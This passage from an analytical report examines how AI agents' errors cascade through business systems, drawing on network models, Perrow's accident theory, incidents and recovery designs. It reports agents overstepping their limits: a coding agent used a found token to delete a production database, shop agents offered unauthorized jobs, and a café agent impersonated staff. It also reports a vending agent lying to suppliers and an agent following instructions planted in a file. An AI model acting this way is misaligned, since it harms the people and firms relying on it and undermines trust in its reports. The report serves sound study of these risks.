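The dependent pair does only slightly worse than a single network at first, then collapses when *p* falls below 2.4554/*k*, or about 0.61. A single network shrinks gradually and disappears only at 1/*k*, or 0.25. Adding more networks raises the threshold further. *Robustness of a Tree-like Network of Interdependent Networks* (2011) gives thresholds of 0.2 for one network, 0.49 for two and 0.76 for five, when nodes have an average of five links each.

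A few highly connected nodes usually help a single network survive random failures. Buldyrev and colleagues found that such nodes give less protection when networks depend on each other, because a well-connected node in one may depend on a poorly connected node in another. For example, a firm's central stock database could depend on one small login service.

Experimenters have since observed the abrupt collapse in coupled superconductors, according to the review *Multilayer network science* (2025). The effect therefore exists in at least one physical system, though superconductors are very different from purchasing departments.

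### Weaker dependencies and repair

Real systems rarely depend on each other as completely as the model assumes. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) covers the case where only some nodes depend on the other network. When few enough nodes are dependent, the surviving share of the network falls smoothly to zero as the initial damage increases, although failures still pass back and forth between the networks in steps.

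Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2013), in *Percolation of a general network of networks*, calculated where this change happens. For a pair of random networks that both suffer the initial failure, the critical share of dependent nodes is

*q* = (*k* + 1 − √(1 + 2*k*)) / *k*.

With *k* = 4, this is 0.5, so the networks no longer collapse suddenly if fewer than half the nodes depend on the other network. But this result depends on how the links are arranged. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) studied grid networks, whose nodes connect only to their neighbours, and found that any amount of dependency made the collapse abrupt.

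More realistic models of power grids can even reverse the finding that coupling makes systems more vulnerable. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali and Hines, 2014) compared simple models of spreading failure with models that follow the physics of a grid. In the physical models, stronger coupling between power and communications made the system less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case. One likely reason is that communication links help operators control the grid, though they also create new ways for it to fail.

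*Recovery Coupling in Multilayer Networks* (2020), which drew on recovery times from millions of power grid failures, also reports limited direct evidence of failures spreading between infrastructures. Communication failures, for example, rarely cause electrical ones. Repairs depend much more clearly on other networks, because crews need roads to reach the damage and phones to coordinate. A retailer would have a similar problem if its agent's mistake also damaged the order records that staff needed to find the mistake.

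Di Muro and La Rocca (2015), in *Recovery of Interdependent Networks*, modeled cascades in which failed nodes next to the largest working group have some chance of being repaired. If that chance is above a critical value, the cascade stops and the whole system recovers; otherwise the system collapses abruptly.

### From power stations to purchasing agents

In the original model, a failed node stops working, but all the retailer's systems kept working with the wrong quantity. This mismatch matters because people usually notice when a system stops, but they can miss a wrong number for weeks.

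The model also treats every dependency as equally important. *Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) instead weights each supplier by its share of the buyer's spending, so a firm that buys 2 percent of its inputs from a failed supplier suffers less than one that buys 90 percent.

Adding money to the model requires rules for who pays and when a participant withdraws. *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* (2026) applies several cascade models, including this one, to power projects that share the cost of upgrading the grid. If five projects share a $50 million upgrade equally, each pays $10 million. If one developer withdraws, the other four owe $12.5 million each, and the increase may cause another to withdraw. Even there, the match with the original model is only approximate, because one withdrawal affects many projects at once.

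The model also leaves out time. It includes the number of stages in a cascade but not whether a stage takes a second or a month, which matters a great deal when people can step in between stages.

Nobody appears to have fitted the interdependent-network model to AI agents. To do so, researchers would need to know which business systems depend on which others and how often errors pass between them. The closest work may be Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, who adapted a model of infectious disease to a single network of agents. They followed one false claim, which an agent can receive, repeat or reject. In the simplest version, an agent that repeats the claim passes it on to an average of

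*R* = *q* × *τ* × *k*

others, where *k* is the number of agents it can contact, *τ* is the average exposure it causes through each link, and *q* is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim. (This *q* is unrelated to the share of dependent nodes above.) The claim tends to spread if *R* is above 1 and die out if it is below 1.

Niu and colleagues also considered the benefit of links. If each agent is right 65 percent of the time and their errors are independent, an agent has to compare answers with 16 others for the majority to be right 90 percent of the time. With *τ* = 0.12 and *q* = 1/3, *R* is 0.64 for 16 contacts and 1.2 for 30. In simulations with 32 agents, this increase in contacts raised the chance that the claim reached at least seven of them from 4.6 to 19.6 percent, so most errors stayed small even when *R* was above 1. If each agent instead divides a fixed amount of communication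 among its contacts, extra links do not change *R*.

The researchers then tested six copies of the language model grok-4.3 on 36 invented tasks. As the number of links per agent rose from two to five, the average number of direct contacts that adopted a planted error rose from 0.67 to 1.67, which was one third of the exposed agents in both cases. The researchers had told the agents how reliable each source was, and the agents followed that information in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore confirms that more links expose more agents, but it doesn't show how readily agents adopt errors in real work.

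### Where an error can stop

The same arithmetic can describe absorption. Suppose every system with a wrong quantity passes it to three others. If each of those has a 60 percent chance of catching the error, an average of 1.2 new systems accept it, and it tends to spread. If the chance is 70 percent, the average is 0.9 and the error eventually dies out, though it can still be expensive because it will have affected ten systems on average by then. A small improvement in checking can therefore determine whether an error keeps spreading.

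Several features of commerce could make mistakes more likely to be caught. Claims about how they affect agents' errors rest mostly on reasoning, because there is little direct evidence.

Delivery times and invoice periods give people a chance to catch an error. If the retailer's supplier ships five days after an order and a buyer reviews open orders once a week, the review has about a 71 percent chance of coming before shipment. The 30-day invoice leaves more time before any money moves. Neither delay helps with the discount, which the pricing program may apply within minutes. Delay can also enlarge the error if the agent repeats the wrong order every day until someone notices.

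A salesperson at another firm may remember that the retailer normally buys four cases, which is independent evidence that 40 is wrong. If two independent checks each catch half of all errors, only a quarter get past both. But a check adds nothing if it relies on the same mistaken entry, as the retailer's comparison of invoice, order and delivery note does.

Differences between systems can stop an error from spreading because one firm's software may be unable to read or act on another's records. Agents built on different models are also less likely to make the same mistake. However, differences also cause errors. The retailer's mistake happened because it counted units while its supplier counted cases.

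Low transaction values limit the damage from each mistake. At about five cents each, a thousand mistaken blockchain payments would cost about $50. This protection disappears if an agent repeats the payment millions of times or starts making larger purchases.

The range of actions that lets a general agent spread an error may also let it correct its own mistake in ways that a trading algorithm cannot. If it notices the wrong quantity, it can write to the supplier, remove the discount and correct the stock record. But it has to notice the mistake first, and the agents in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied rarely acted on evidence of one.

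### Complexity and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" helps explain when these protections are likely to work. Perrow classified systems by their interactions and their coupling. Interactions are linear if one step leads to the next as people expect, and complex if parts affect each other in ways that people did not plan and cannot easily see. Coupling is loose if there is spare time or another way to finish the job, and tight if one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that nobody can intervene.

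Accidents are hardest to prevent when interactions are complex and coupling is tight. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), small failures can then combine into a disaster even if each component appears to work as intended.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear interactions** | An agent orders office paper, and a manager reviews the order before shipment. The mistake is easy to see and fix. | An agent pays for data queries within seconds. Nobody can intervene in time, but a spending limit can stop the loss. |
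| **Complex interactions** | One stock record affects prices, orders and warehouse bookings, but staff approve the changes each evening. They may be puzzled, but they have time to investigate. | The same record triggers new prices, orders and bookings within minutes. The error can spread before anyone understands it. |

Knight Capital's failure was complex because old code reacted unexpectedly to a reused setting, and tightly coupled because staff had little time to work out why. Citigroup's algorithm left more slack by spreading its sales over the day.

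A single firm can have both loose and tight coupling. The retailer's invoice is loosely coupled to its bank account because payment is due in 30 days, while its stock record is tightly coupled to its prices. Classifying each link therefore makes more sense than calling a whole firm safe or dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) similarly cautions that applying Perrow's theory to an AI deployment requires describing the actual interactions.

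General agents probably make interactions more complex. According to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), agents may choose their tools while working, so the chain of systems can differ each time. Whether agents also tighten coupling depends on how firms use them. An agent that drafts orders for a buyer to approve keeps the old delays, but one that places the orders itself removes them.

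### Official and scholarly positions

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) summarises reports published between 2023 and 2025 by the OECD, the Financial Stability Board and the Bank for International Settlements. These institutions expect AI to improve efficiency, monitoring and compliance, but they warn that many firms may depend on the same suppliers, that similar models may behave alike, and that automated decisions may spread quickly. The warnings are about the financial system, where coupling is often tight, and apply less directly to a retailer that waits a week for a delivery.

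Gong argues that the effect of AI on markets depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how institutions distribute, connect and govern them. Gong expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents working mainly under supervision or within narrow limits. The argument is mostly theoretical, and Gong says the paper's small empirical study does not validate the full model.

In a 2025 report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, Reid and colleagues argued that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. One reason is that agents may reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently. Another is that agents built on similar models may fail on the same inputs. The report covered agents within one organisation.

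In 2026, Reid and colleagues extended the argument to agents that work across organisations. A firm that governs every agent in a system can change or stop any of them. When several firms share a platform under agreed rules, each loses some of that control, and on the open internet there may be no central authority. Some failures between firms can therefore fall outside any single firm's controls.

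*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a risk it calls "Strong Coupling", in which agents may rely on and trust other agents even when those agents' actions have harmful effects. The agents' checks would then be less independent, so adding agents would not make an error much more likely to be caught.

A more optimistic view is that ordinary institutions will cope. Firms already handle human buyers' mistakes with credit limits, returns, insurance, contracts and audits, and they could handle agents' mistakes the same way. Gong's forecast of bounded autonomy partly supports this view, because supervised agents would leave people time to use those methods. Dividing responsibility among several people or firms can also provide effective checks when everyone's role and power to intervene are clear, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* accepts.

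The optimists and the Gradient Institute disagree mainly about whether these checks will remain effective as agents work faster and across more firms. Current experience cannot settle the question because, by default, a person still has to confirm each purchase in the large retail products, so their use so far does not show what happens without that delay.

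## What incidents and experiments show

A few companies have given agents more freedom than the large retail products allow and published accounts of what went wrong. Several of the most revealing failures involved no payment. One software company lost its database during a routine coding task. The other companies ran experiments in which agents managed shops and a café with real customers and money.

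### PocketOS, 24 April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments, customers and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the production database that PocketOS's customers were using. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours later, before he knew whether he would get the data back. Railway, which hosted the database, gives its account in Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

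The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers test changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch. According to Crane, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage space that holds a database. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

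Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, but it gave access to everything in the Railway account. The agent sent one request with the token, and Railway took nine seconds to delete the volume that held the production data.

Five protections might have prevented the deletion or made it easy to reverse, but none of them worked for this request.

| Protection | Why it did not help |
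|---|---|
| Rules in the agent's instructions | They were text for the model to follow, and no software enforced them. |
| Separate staging environment | The token also worked in production. |
| Tokens with narrower access | Railway offered some, but the steps for creating a token did not make the choice clear. |
| 48 hours to undo a deletion | This applied to deletions made on Railway's dashboard, not to requests sent directly by a program. |
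| Backups | According to Crane, Railway kept them on the same volume as the data. |

The rule about destructive commands, which the agent later quoted, was also narrow. It mentioned only commands for Git, a program that tracks versions of code, but the agent deleted the volume with a web request.

Crane writes that every Railway token gave full access, while Abdelwahab describes some limited to a single workspace, project or environment. As he describes them, these tokens restrict where a program can act but not what it can do there. If Crane had used one for the production environment, the agent might still have been able to delete the production database. A token that could only change web addresses would have prevented the deletion.

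The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, which lacked every reservation and new customer added since. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. Stripe was also still charging newer clients whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

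Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab. Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the dashboard. It also extended the 48-hour undo period to requests from programs. Tom's Hardware read the company's post as an apparent admission of some responsibility.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weaker evidence than a record of the request, because the model generated the explanation afterwards and may have produced a plausible one rather than the true one. Both companies also had reasons to blame someone else, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was promoting its own tools for agents. But they agree that the agent found the token, that the token had far more access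 than its purpose required, and that the request took effect immediately.

### An office shop with a person approving purchases

The office shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) had a firm control on payments, but its agents still made mistakes with contracts, hiring and authority. Anthropic ran the shop in its San Francisco lunchroom with Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses. An agent called Claudius found products, set prices and dealt with customers, mostly Anthropic employees.

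In the first phase, Claudius lost money and sold some goods, notably tungsten cubes, far below cost. That phase was partly staged. According to Anthropic, the e-mail tool could not send real messages, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius a customer database, better stock records, a web browser and a tool for collecting payments from customers. Claudius still could not pay suppliers, so it had to ask a person before buying anything.

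One employee asked Claudius to fix a price for a large amount of onions to be bought in January. Anthropic had by then added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive, and Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. If the market price turned out higher, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if it was lower, the customer would pay the shop. At $0.80 a pound, the top of the range Cash had found, the shop would have owed $60. Few spending limits would block a sum that small, but the US Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans contracts of this kind. Another employee pointed this out, and Cash cancelled the plan.

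An employee told Claudius that several people had taken items from the shop's fridge without paying. Claudius proposed to message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then offered the employee a job as the shop's security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

The agents also lost track of who was in charge. While employees were choosing a name for the chief-executive agent, someone convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir. The same person then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir himself was now the chief executive, and the experiment's supervisors had to put Seymour Cash back in charge.

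The agents did all this by writing messages, and the rule that a person must approve purchases did not cover messages. In all three cases, someone who happened to be reading the conversation noticed the mistake and stepped in. In a private chat with an outside customer, there might have been no one to do that.

Anthropic had added Cash partly to stop Claudius from giving goods away. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also cost the shop revenue. Cash denied more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. The rise in refunds and credits as discounts fell resembles the case in which an agent is refused one action and takes another that is permitted. However, Anthropic was also changing other parts of the system, so the effect of adding Cash can't be isolated from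 these figures.

Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots, so Cash's approval was not an independent check. Anthropic got better results by requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers. The quoted prices and delivery times went up, but they became more realistic.

Project Vend shows what kinds of mistakes an agent can make, but not how often it would make them in an ordinary shop. Anthropic's employees spent months trying to trick the agents, and the company later invited *Wall Street Journal* reporters to try as well. The agents improved a great deal in honest dealings, and the shop's losing weeks became rare.

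### Agents that hire staff and stock a café

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of larger businesses. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that an agent called Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also made mistakes in their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders.

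According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs formally employs the two full-time workers itself and guarantees their pay, so it would still owe them their wages even if Luna spent its whole budget on unwanted stock. This guarantee does not check any of Luna's actions, and a scheduling mistake can still disrupt the workers' week.

Daily Sabah reports that Mona, another of the company's agents, started at a café in Stockholm with basic instructions to make a profit, be friendly and work out the operational details. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' description of Mona's purchases. Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones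 for the fresh sandwiches.

These mistakes stayed within purchasing and stock. The staff noticed them and displayed Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

Mona impersonated two employees in e-mails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. An official who relied on one of these e-mails might have held the employees responsible for something they never wrote.

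An agent can also cause harm by failing to pay. According to Daily Sabah, Andon Labs found in an earlier simulation of a vending business that its agent promised customers refunds it never issued and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices. A spending limit only blocks payments that an agent attempts, so it cannot detect a promised payment that the agent never made.

### Which failures crossed domains

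| Failure | Type of action | How far the effects went | Loss and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crossed domains** | | | |
| PocketOS deletion | Using a token, deleting data | From software testing to customer data, bookings and billing, and to work at client firms | More than a day of disruption; Railway recovered the data |
| Project Vend's vote | Sending messages | From choosing a name to control of the shop | Supervisors restored the original chief executive |
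| **Stopped before crossing** | | | |
| Onion contract | Agreeing terms | Could have led from a sale to a breach of the law | None; an employee intervened |
| Security job | Offering work | Could have led from missing stock to an employment dispute | None; an employee intervened |
| **Stayed in one domain** | | | |
| Project Vend's refunds and credits | Returning money or giving credit | Sales | Lost revenue |
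| Café orders | Buying goods | Purchasing and stock | Food the café could not use as planned |

Of these failures, only the PocketOS deletion both crossed domains and caused serious harm. The agent was writing software rather than buying or selling, so the incident was not strictly agent commerce. But a purchasing agent that can also run code could find a forgotten token in the same way.

Other deletions did great damage in a single domain. Crane mentions a person who asked Cursor to find duplicate articles and watched it delete a dissertation, the operating system, programs and personal data. He also mentions a $57,000 loss from the deletion of a website's content management system. He lists both cases in a complaint against Cursor and gives few details. During tests in 2026, AI laboratories' agents also reached systems belonging to outside organisations.

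No error in the table's cases passed from one firm's agent to another's and then to a third firm. The PocketOS deletion comes closest, since it disrupted many rental firms at once. But it did so because they all depended on the same software, which is closer to the dependency in a network model than to a chain of mistaken orders.

### How often agents exceed their instructions

The agent at PocketOS was able to delete the database, but its user had not asked it to. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents do something their user has not authorized, whether or not it causes harm.

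One study collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority from online forums, news reports, legal documents and research papers. For each case, it recorded the user's instruction, what would complete the task, and which actions would go beyond the instruction. In one case, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. Reading the forum is part of the task, but posting from the user's account is not. One agent reported the correct fix but had also published sensitive code in a forum reply.

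The researchers turned the 44 cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the consequences and the pressure on the agent. The pressure could come from the instruction, a file, another person's message or an event during the task. Each task ran in a simulated environment where the unauthorized action was technically possible but never necessary. The agent could also question a simulated user, who refused any proposal outside the task.

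GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 each attempted all 286 tasks at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across combinations of model, effort and harness.

| Comparison | Unauthorized action | Unauthorized action |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm from the action (91 pairs of tasks) | With harm: 17.9% | Without harm: 20.8% |
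| Source of pressure (87 pairs of tasks) | Malicious instruction: 17.6% | Ordinary circumstances: 23.5% |
| Reasoning effort (all runs) | Low: 19.3% | High: 19.1% |
| Question to the user before finishing (all runs) | Asked: 14.0% | Did not ask: 21.6% |

The difference between actions with and without direct harm could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more careful when the action would harm someone's safety or privacy. A firm therefore cannot assume that agents exceed their authority only when little is at stake.

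Agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressure than when someone had planted malicious instructions. The PocketOS incident fits this pattern, because it began with a credential mismatch and nobody attacked the agent. Security tools that look for planted instructions would have found none.

Agents that asked the user a question before finishing exceeded their authority less often. This relationship remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, effort and setting, but it does not prove that asking prevents the mistake, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the limit is obvious. The simulated user also refused every unauthorized proposal, while a busy person might approve one without reading it, as Citigroup's trader did with the warnings. The share of runs in which the agent asked ranged from 8.3 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 45.6 percent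 for Claude Sonnet 5.

A firm that checks only whether the work got done would miss most of these failures. Agents completed the task in 6,327 runs, and in 1,209 of those, or 19.1 percent, they also did something unauthorized. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority more often in Anthropic's harness (18.9 percent of runs) than in OpenAI's (13.5 percent), so a firm cannot rely on a model's score from a different setup.

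Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them, but this applies only to tasks like those in the benchmark. Each of those tasks derives from a case in which an agent exceeded its authority, and each puts some pressure on the agent to do so again. The rate in everyday work could be much lower. The true rate on the benchmark tasks could also be higher than reported, because the researchers counted only the unauthorized actions they had specified in advance.

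The scoring seems fairly reliable. A language model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them without seeing its verdicts agreed with it on 97. But the tasks had a five-minute deadline, so they provide little evidence about work that lasts for days. The benchmark also records whether an agent took an unauthorized action, but not which other systems that action would have affected.

Goel's much smaller test suggests that agents exceed their tasks partly because they use more powerful tools than they need. In four of ten runs, the agent used system commands for a task that required only reading and writing files. In another scenario, it followed instructions planted in a file in nine of ten runs.

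Other experiments let people attack working agents. Ruan (2026) summarises one, *Agents of Chaos*, in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks testing live agents and produced 16 case studies. In Ruan's summary, the failures came from combining language models with memory, tools and delegated authority, rather than from defects in individual models. This matches what happened at PocketOS, where the token and the missing undo period mattered at least as much as the model's decision. Because the researchers were looking for failures, their 16 cases cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

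### How common the failures are

Few published accounts of agents in commerce count the tasks that went well, so most cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a network of seven vending machines with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. The Stockholm café earned 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,700, in its first two weeks. The agents therefore handled a good deal of ordinary business alongside the strange orders and job offers, but sales figures do not show how many decisions they made or how many of those someone had to correct.

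Public reports also favour failures that make good stories, such as a deleted database or a shelf of useless groceries. A founder who loses his data has a reason to publicise it, but a firm whose agent made an expensive mistake in private has good reasons to keep quiet. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their 44 original cases come from public English-language sources and may reflect which failures people share.

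Cross-domain failures may be especially likely to go unreported because their cause can be hard to trace, as in the invented example of the retailer's order. PocketOS knew within minutes that its data was gone, but if real firms have had failures like the retailer's, some may have attributed the loss to a bad month.

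## Undoing an error that has reached several systems

PocketOS eventually got its data back, but its clients had already spent a Saturday without their bookings. Once an error has spread through several systems, repairing it depends on who can reverse each action, how quickly and at what cost.

| Action | Who can reverse it | Time available | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order on an exchange | The sender, or the exchange if the trade is clearly erroneous | For the sender, until the order trades | Little before the trade; afterwards, any loss on an offsetting trade | Any price movement the order caused |
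| Card payment | The seller, or the card issuer after a dispute | The seller's return period; for US credit card billing disputes, generally 60 days from the statement | Usually falls on the seller | Goods to return and a dispute on the seller's record |
| Wire transfer | The sender's bank before the next bank accepts the transfer; after that, other banks or the recipient must cooperate | Often minutes or hours | Fees, plus any money the recipient keeps | A claim against the recipient |
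| Stablecoin transfer | Usually only the recipient, by sending the tokens back | No deadline, but no right to a reversal either | A network fee, plus any tokens the recipient keeps | Both transfers on the blockchain |
| Signed contract | The other party, or a court | Whatever the contract or the law allows | A cancellation fee or damages | Work the other party has already done |
| Code change | The firm's software team | As long as the firm keeps the old version | Staff time and perhaps downtime | Records and decisions the faulty version produced |
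| Deleted data | Whoever holds a backup | Until the backup expires | Minutes to days of disruption | Gaps for anything entered since the backup |
| Sent message | Nobody, once someone has read it | None after that | The effort of sending a correction | What the reader knows and has done because of it |

A firm can often restore its own code and data without asking anyone. To reverse most other actions, it needs help from an outsider who may have no reason to give it. Delay makes most reversals harder, so an error that nobody notices for a month may be permanent even if every step was reversible on the first day.

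### Sagas

Database engineers faced a smaller version of this problem in the 1980s. A long transaction could tie up parts of a database and delay many short ones. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed dividing the long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga, and letting other work run between them. The database system guarantees that either the whole saga finishes or compensating transactions amend the completed part.

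Each step, T1 to Tn, has a compensating action, C1 to Cn. If T4 fails, the system runs C3, then C2, then C1, because a later step may depend on an earlier one. A travel agent's software, for example, might cancel an airport transfer before cancelling the flight it was meant to meet.

Compensation corrects an error while keeping later valid changes, which restoring an old copy would erase. Suppose the retailer's agent recorded 400 incoming units instead of 40, and the retailer then sold five units. Restoring the previous day's stock record would correct the quantity but erase the five sales. A compensating action would subtract 360 from the incoming units and leave the sales unchanged.

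*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* explains that compensation leaves in place the effects of any other transactions that have already read the wrong value. The database ends up consistent, but not necessarily in the state it would have been in without the error. For instance, customers who bought the product at the mistaken discount would keep the discount.

Something must also trigger a saga's compensating actions. In the retailer's case, the only step that failed was the card payment, and the agent replaced it with an invoice. Every other step succeeded with the wrong quantity, so a saga would have finished normally. If someone noticed the mistake later, the saga's compensating actions would cover the agent's own steps but not the discount or the warehouse booking, which other programs had made.

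### Steps at another firm and steps with no opposite

A retailer can put "cancel the order" in its agent's plan, but the supplier's system does not have to accept the cancellation. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) proposes including the compensating action in the capability token that authorizes the original step. For example, a token for placing an order could also authorize cancelling it within a day. The paper argues that without this, the other firm's agent has no remedy to carry out, but it calls the proposal highly contestable. Firms can check such tokens offline, which makes them difficult to revoke or update quickly, and a supplier would still have to agree to honour the right to cancel.

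Some steps cannot be undone by any firm. *Atomix* (2026), which presents a system for managing the effects of agents' tools, gives a booking example. The agent can get a refund on a flight reservation and cancel a hotel for a fee, but it cannot take back the confirmation e-mail. A sensible agent would therefore send the e-mail last.

Several designs apply this idea more generally. In *CoAgent* (2026), each tool prepares a way to undo its action before it acts. A tool that deletes a database first saves a copy, because the contents could not be reconstructed afterwards. *CoAgent* classes payments and external e-mails as unrecoverable and delays them until agents ahead in the queue have committed their work. *Cordon* (2026) holds back all external effects until it has checked them against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the firm's policy. Once released, they can only be audited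 or compensated for.

Holding actions back works for a confirmation e-mail but not for a negotiation, where the agent must send one message before it knows what to write in the next. For actions that cannot be delayed or undone, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit authorization under the firm's policy. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* likewise argues that the user should decide before an irreversible step, such as paying a non-refundable deposit. It also warns that making the rest of a task very easy to undo changes how people and agents treat the steps that cannot be undone.

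Few agent systems offer a rollback mechanism. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found one in 27 of 435 works.

### The chance of undoing everything

Suppose an error has gone through five steps and the firm has a 90 percent chance of reversing each one. If the chances are independent, the firm can reverse all five with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

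The chances of reversing the error in each system are unlikely to be independent, because one cause can block several reversals. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the original data and the recovery data. A recovery procedure can also pass its tests while relying on a credential that an attacker could use to destroy the backups. Late discovery can also block several reversals, because by then the goods may have left, the recipient may have spent the money and the backup may have expired.

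In an invented case, the firm finds 80 percent of errors early, when it can reverse each step with probability 0.98, and the rest late, when the probability is only 0.58. The average is still 0.9 per step, but successes and failures now tend to cluster. The chance of reversing all five steps rises to about 74 percent, and the chance that at least three stay in place rises from 0.9 percent to about 7 percent. A firm that assumed independence would overestimate how often one or two steps stay in place and badly underestimate how often three or more do.

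### Giving agents the ability to recover

*Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines an agent's whole task as a transaction that is complete only if the result meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system must roll back or compensate for what the agent did. This rule is stricter than a saga that reacts only to failed steps. The rule could catch the retailer's mistake, but only if someone had written a condition requiring the number of units ordered to match the number requested.

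*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that try to undo agents' work. In SagaLLM, a language model writes compensating actions while planning the task, and the system runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions, which a separate "Undo Agent" can reverse. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM for depending on the model to find the right compensating tool and inputs. A model that misread a pack size when ordering could misread it again when cancelling.

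*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) measured the narrower ability to finish a task correctly after a technical fault. Each simulated task was run twice under the same settings, once normally and once with a fault. In the main test, a service carried out the agent's request but its confirmation never arrived. An agent that renews a $1,200 subscription and receives no reply may try again and charge the customer twice.

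Two small open-weight models completed 83.5 percent of 2,880 normal runs. On the tasks they completed normally, they succeeded in only 46.7 percent of runs with a fault. Agents that simply retried duplicated an action in 53.3 percent of all their runs. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better. When they simply retried, they recovered in 21.5 percent of the tasks they could normally complete.

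Recovery depended more on the service than on the model. An idempotency key is a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. In the main test, agents that used keys recovered in 53.5 percent of cases, compared with 42.8 percent for agents that retried without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Only three of the twelve tasks used services that supported keys, and on those tasks the agents using them always recovered. When all twelve tasks supported keys, recovery for the commercial models rose to 97.2 percent, with no duplicates. A log kept by the agent barely helped, because it could not show whether the service had acted.

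The moment of the fault also mattered. Sah and colleagues tested the commercial models on four tasks that a fault could interrupt halfway.

| Method | Recovery if the fault came before the change | During the change | After the change, before confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with an idempotency key, where supported | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check the result, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

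The 26 percent came entirely from one task, in which the agent could see that a new cloud service already existed and go on to the next step. In another task, a leftover lock file stopped the agent, which could see the problem but had no permitted way to fix it.

These results concern carrying out the right action exactly once, which is easier than undoing a wrong one. Sah and colleagues left sagas out of the comparison because their agents had no prepared list of actions for undoing earlier ones. They also did not test faults during compensation, such as a refund whose confirmation is lost. An agent that retried could send the refund twice.

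### Trades at 250 times the market price

Contracts are usually the hardest step to undo, because the other party may profit from the mistake and refuse to cancel. A firm may be technically able to reverse a contract but have no right to do so, like the exchange in the Singapore Court of Appeal case *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

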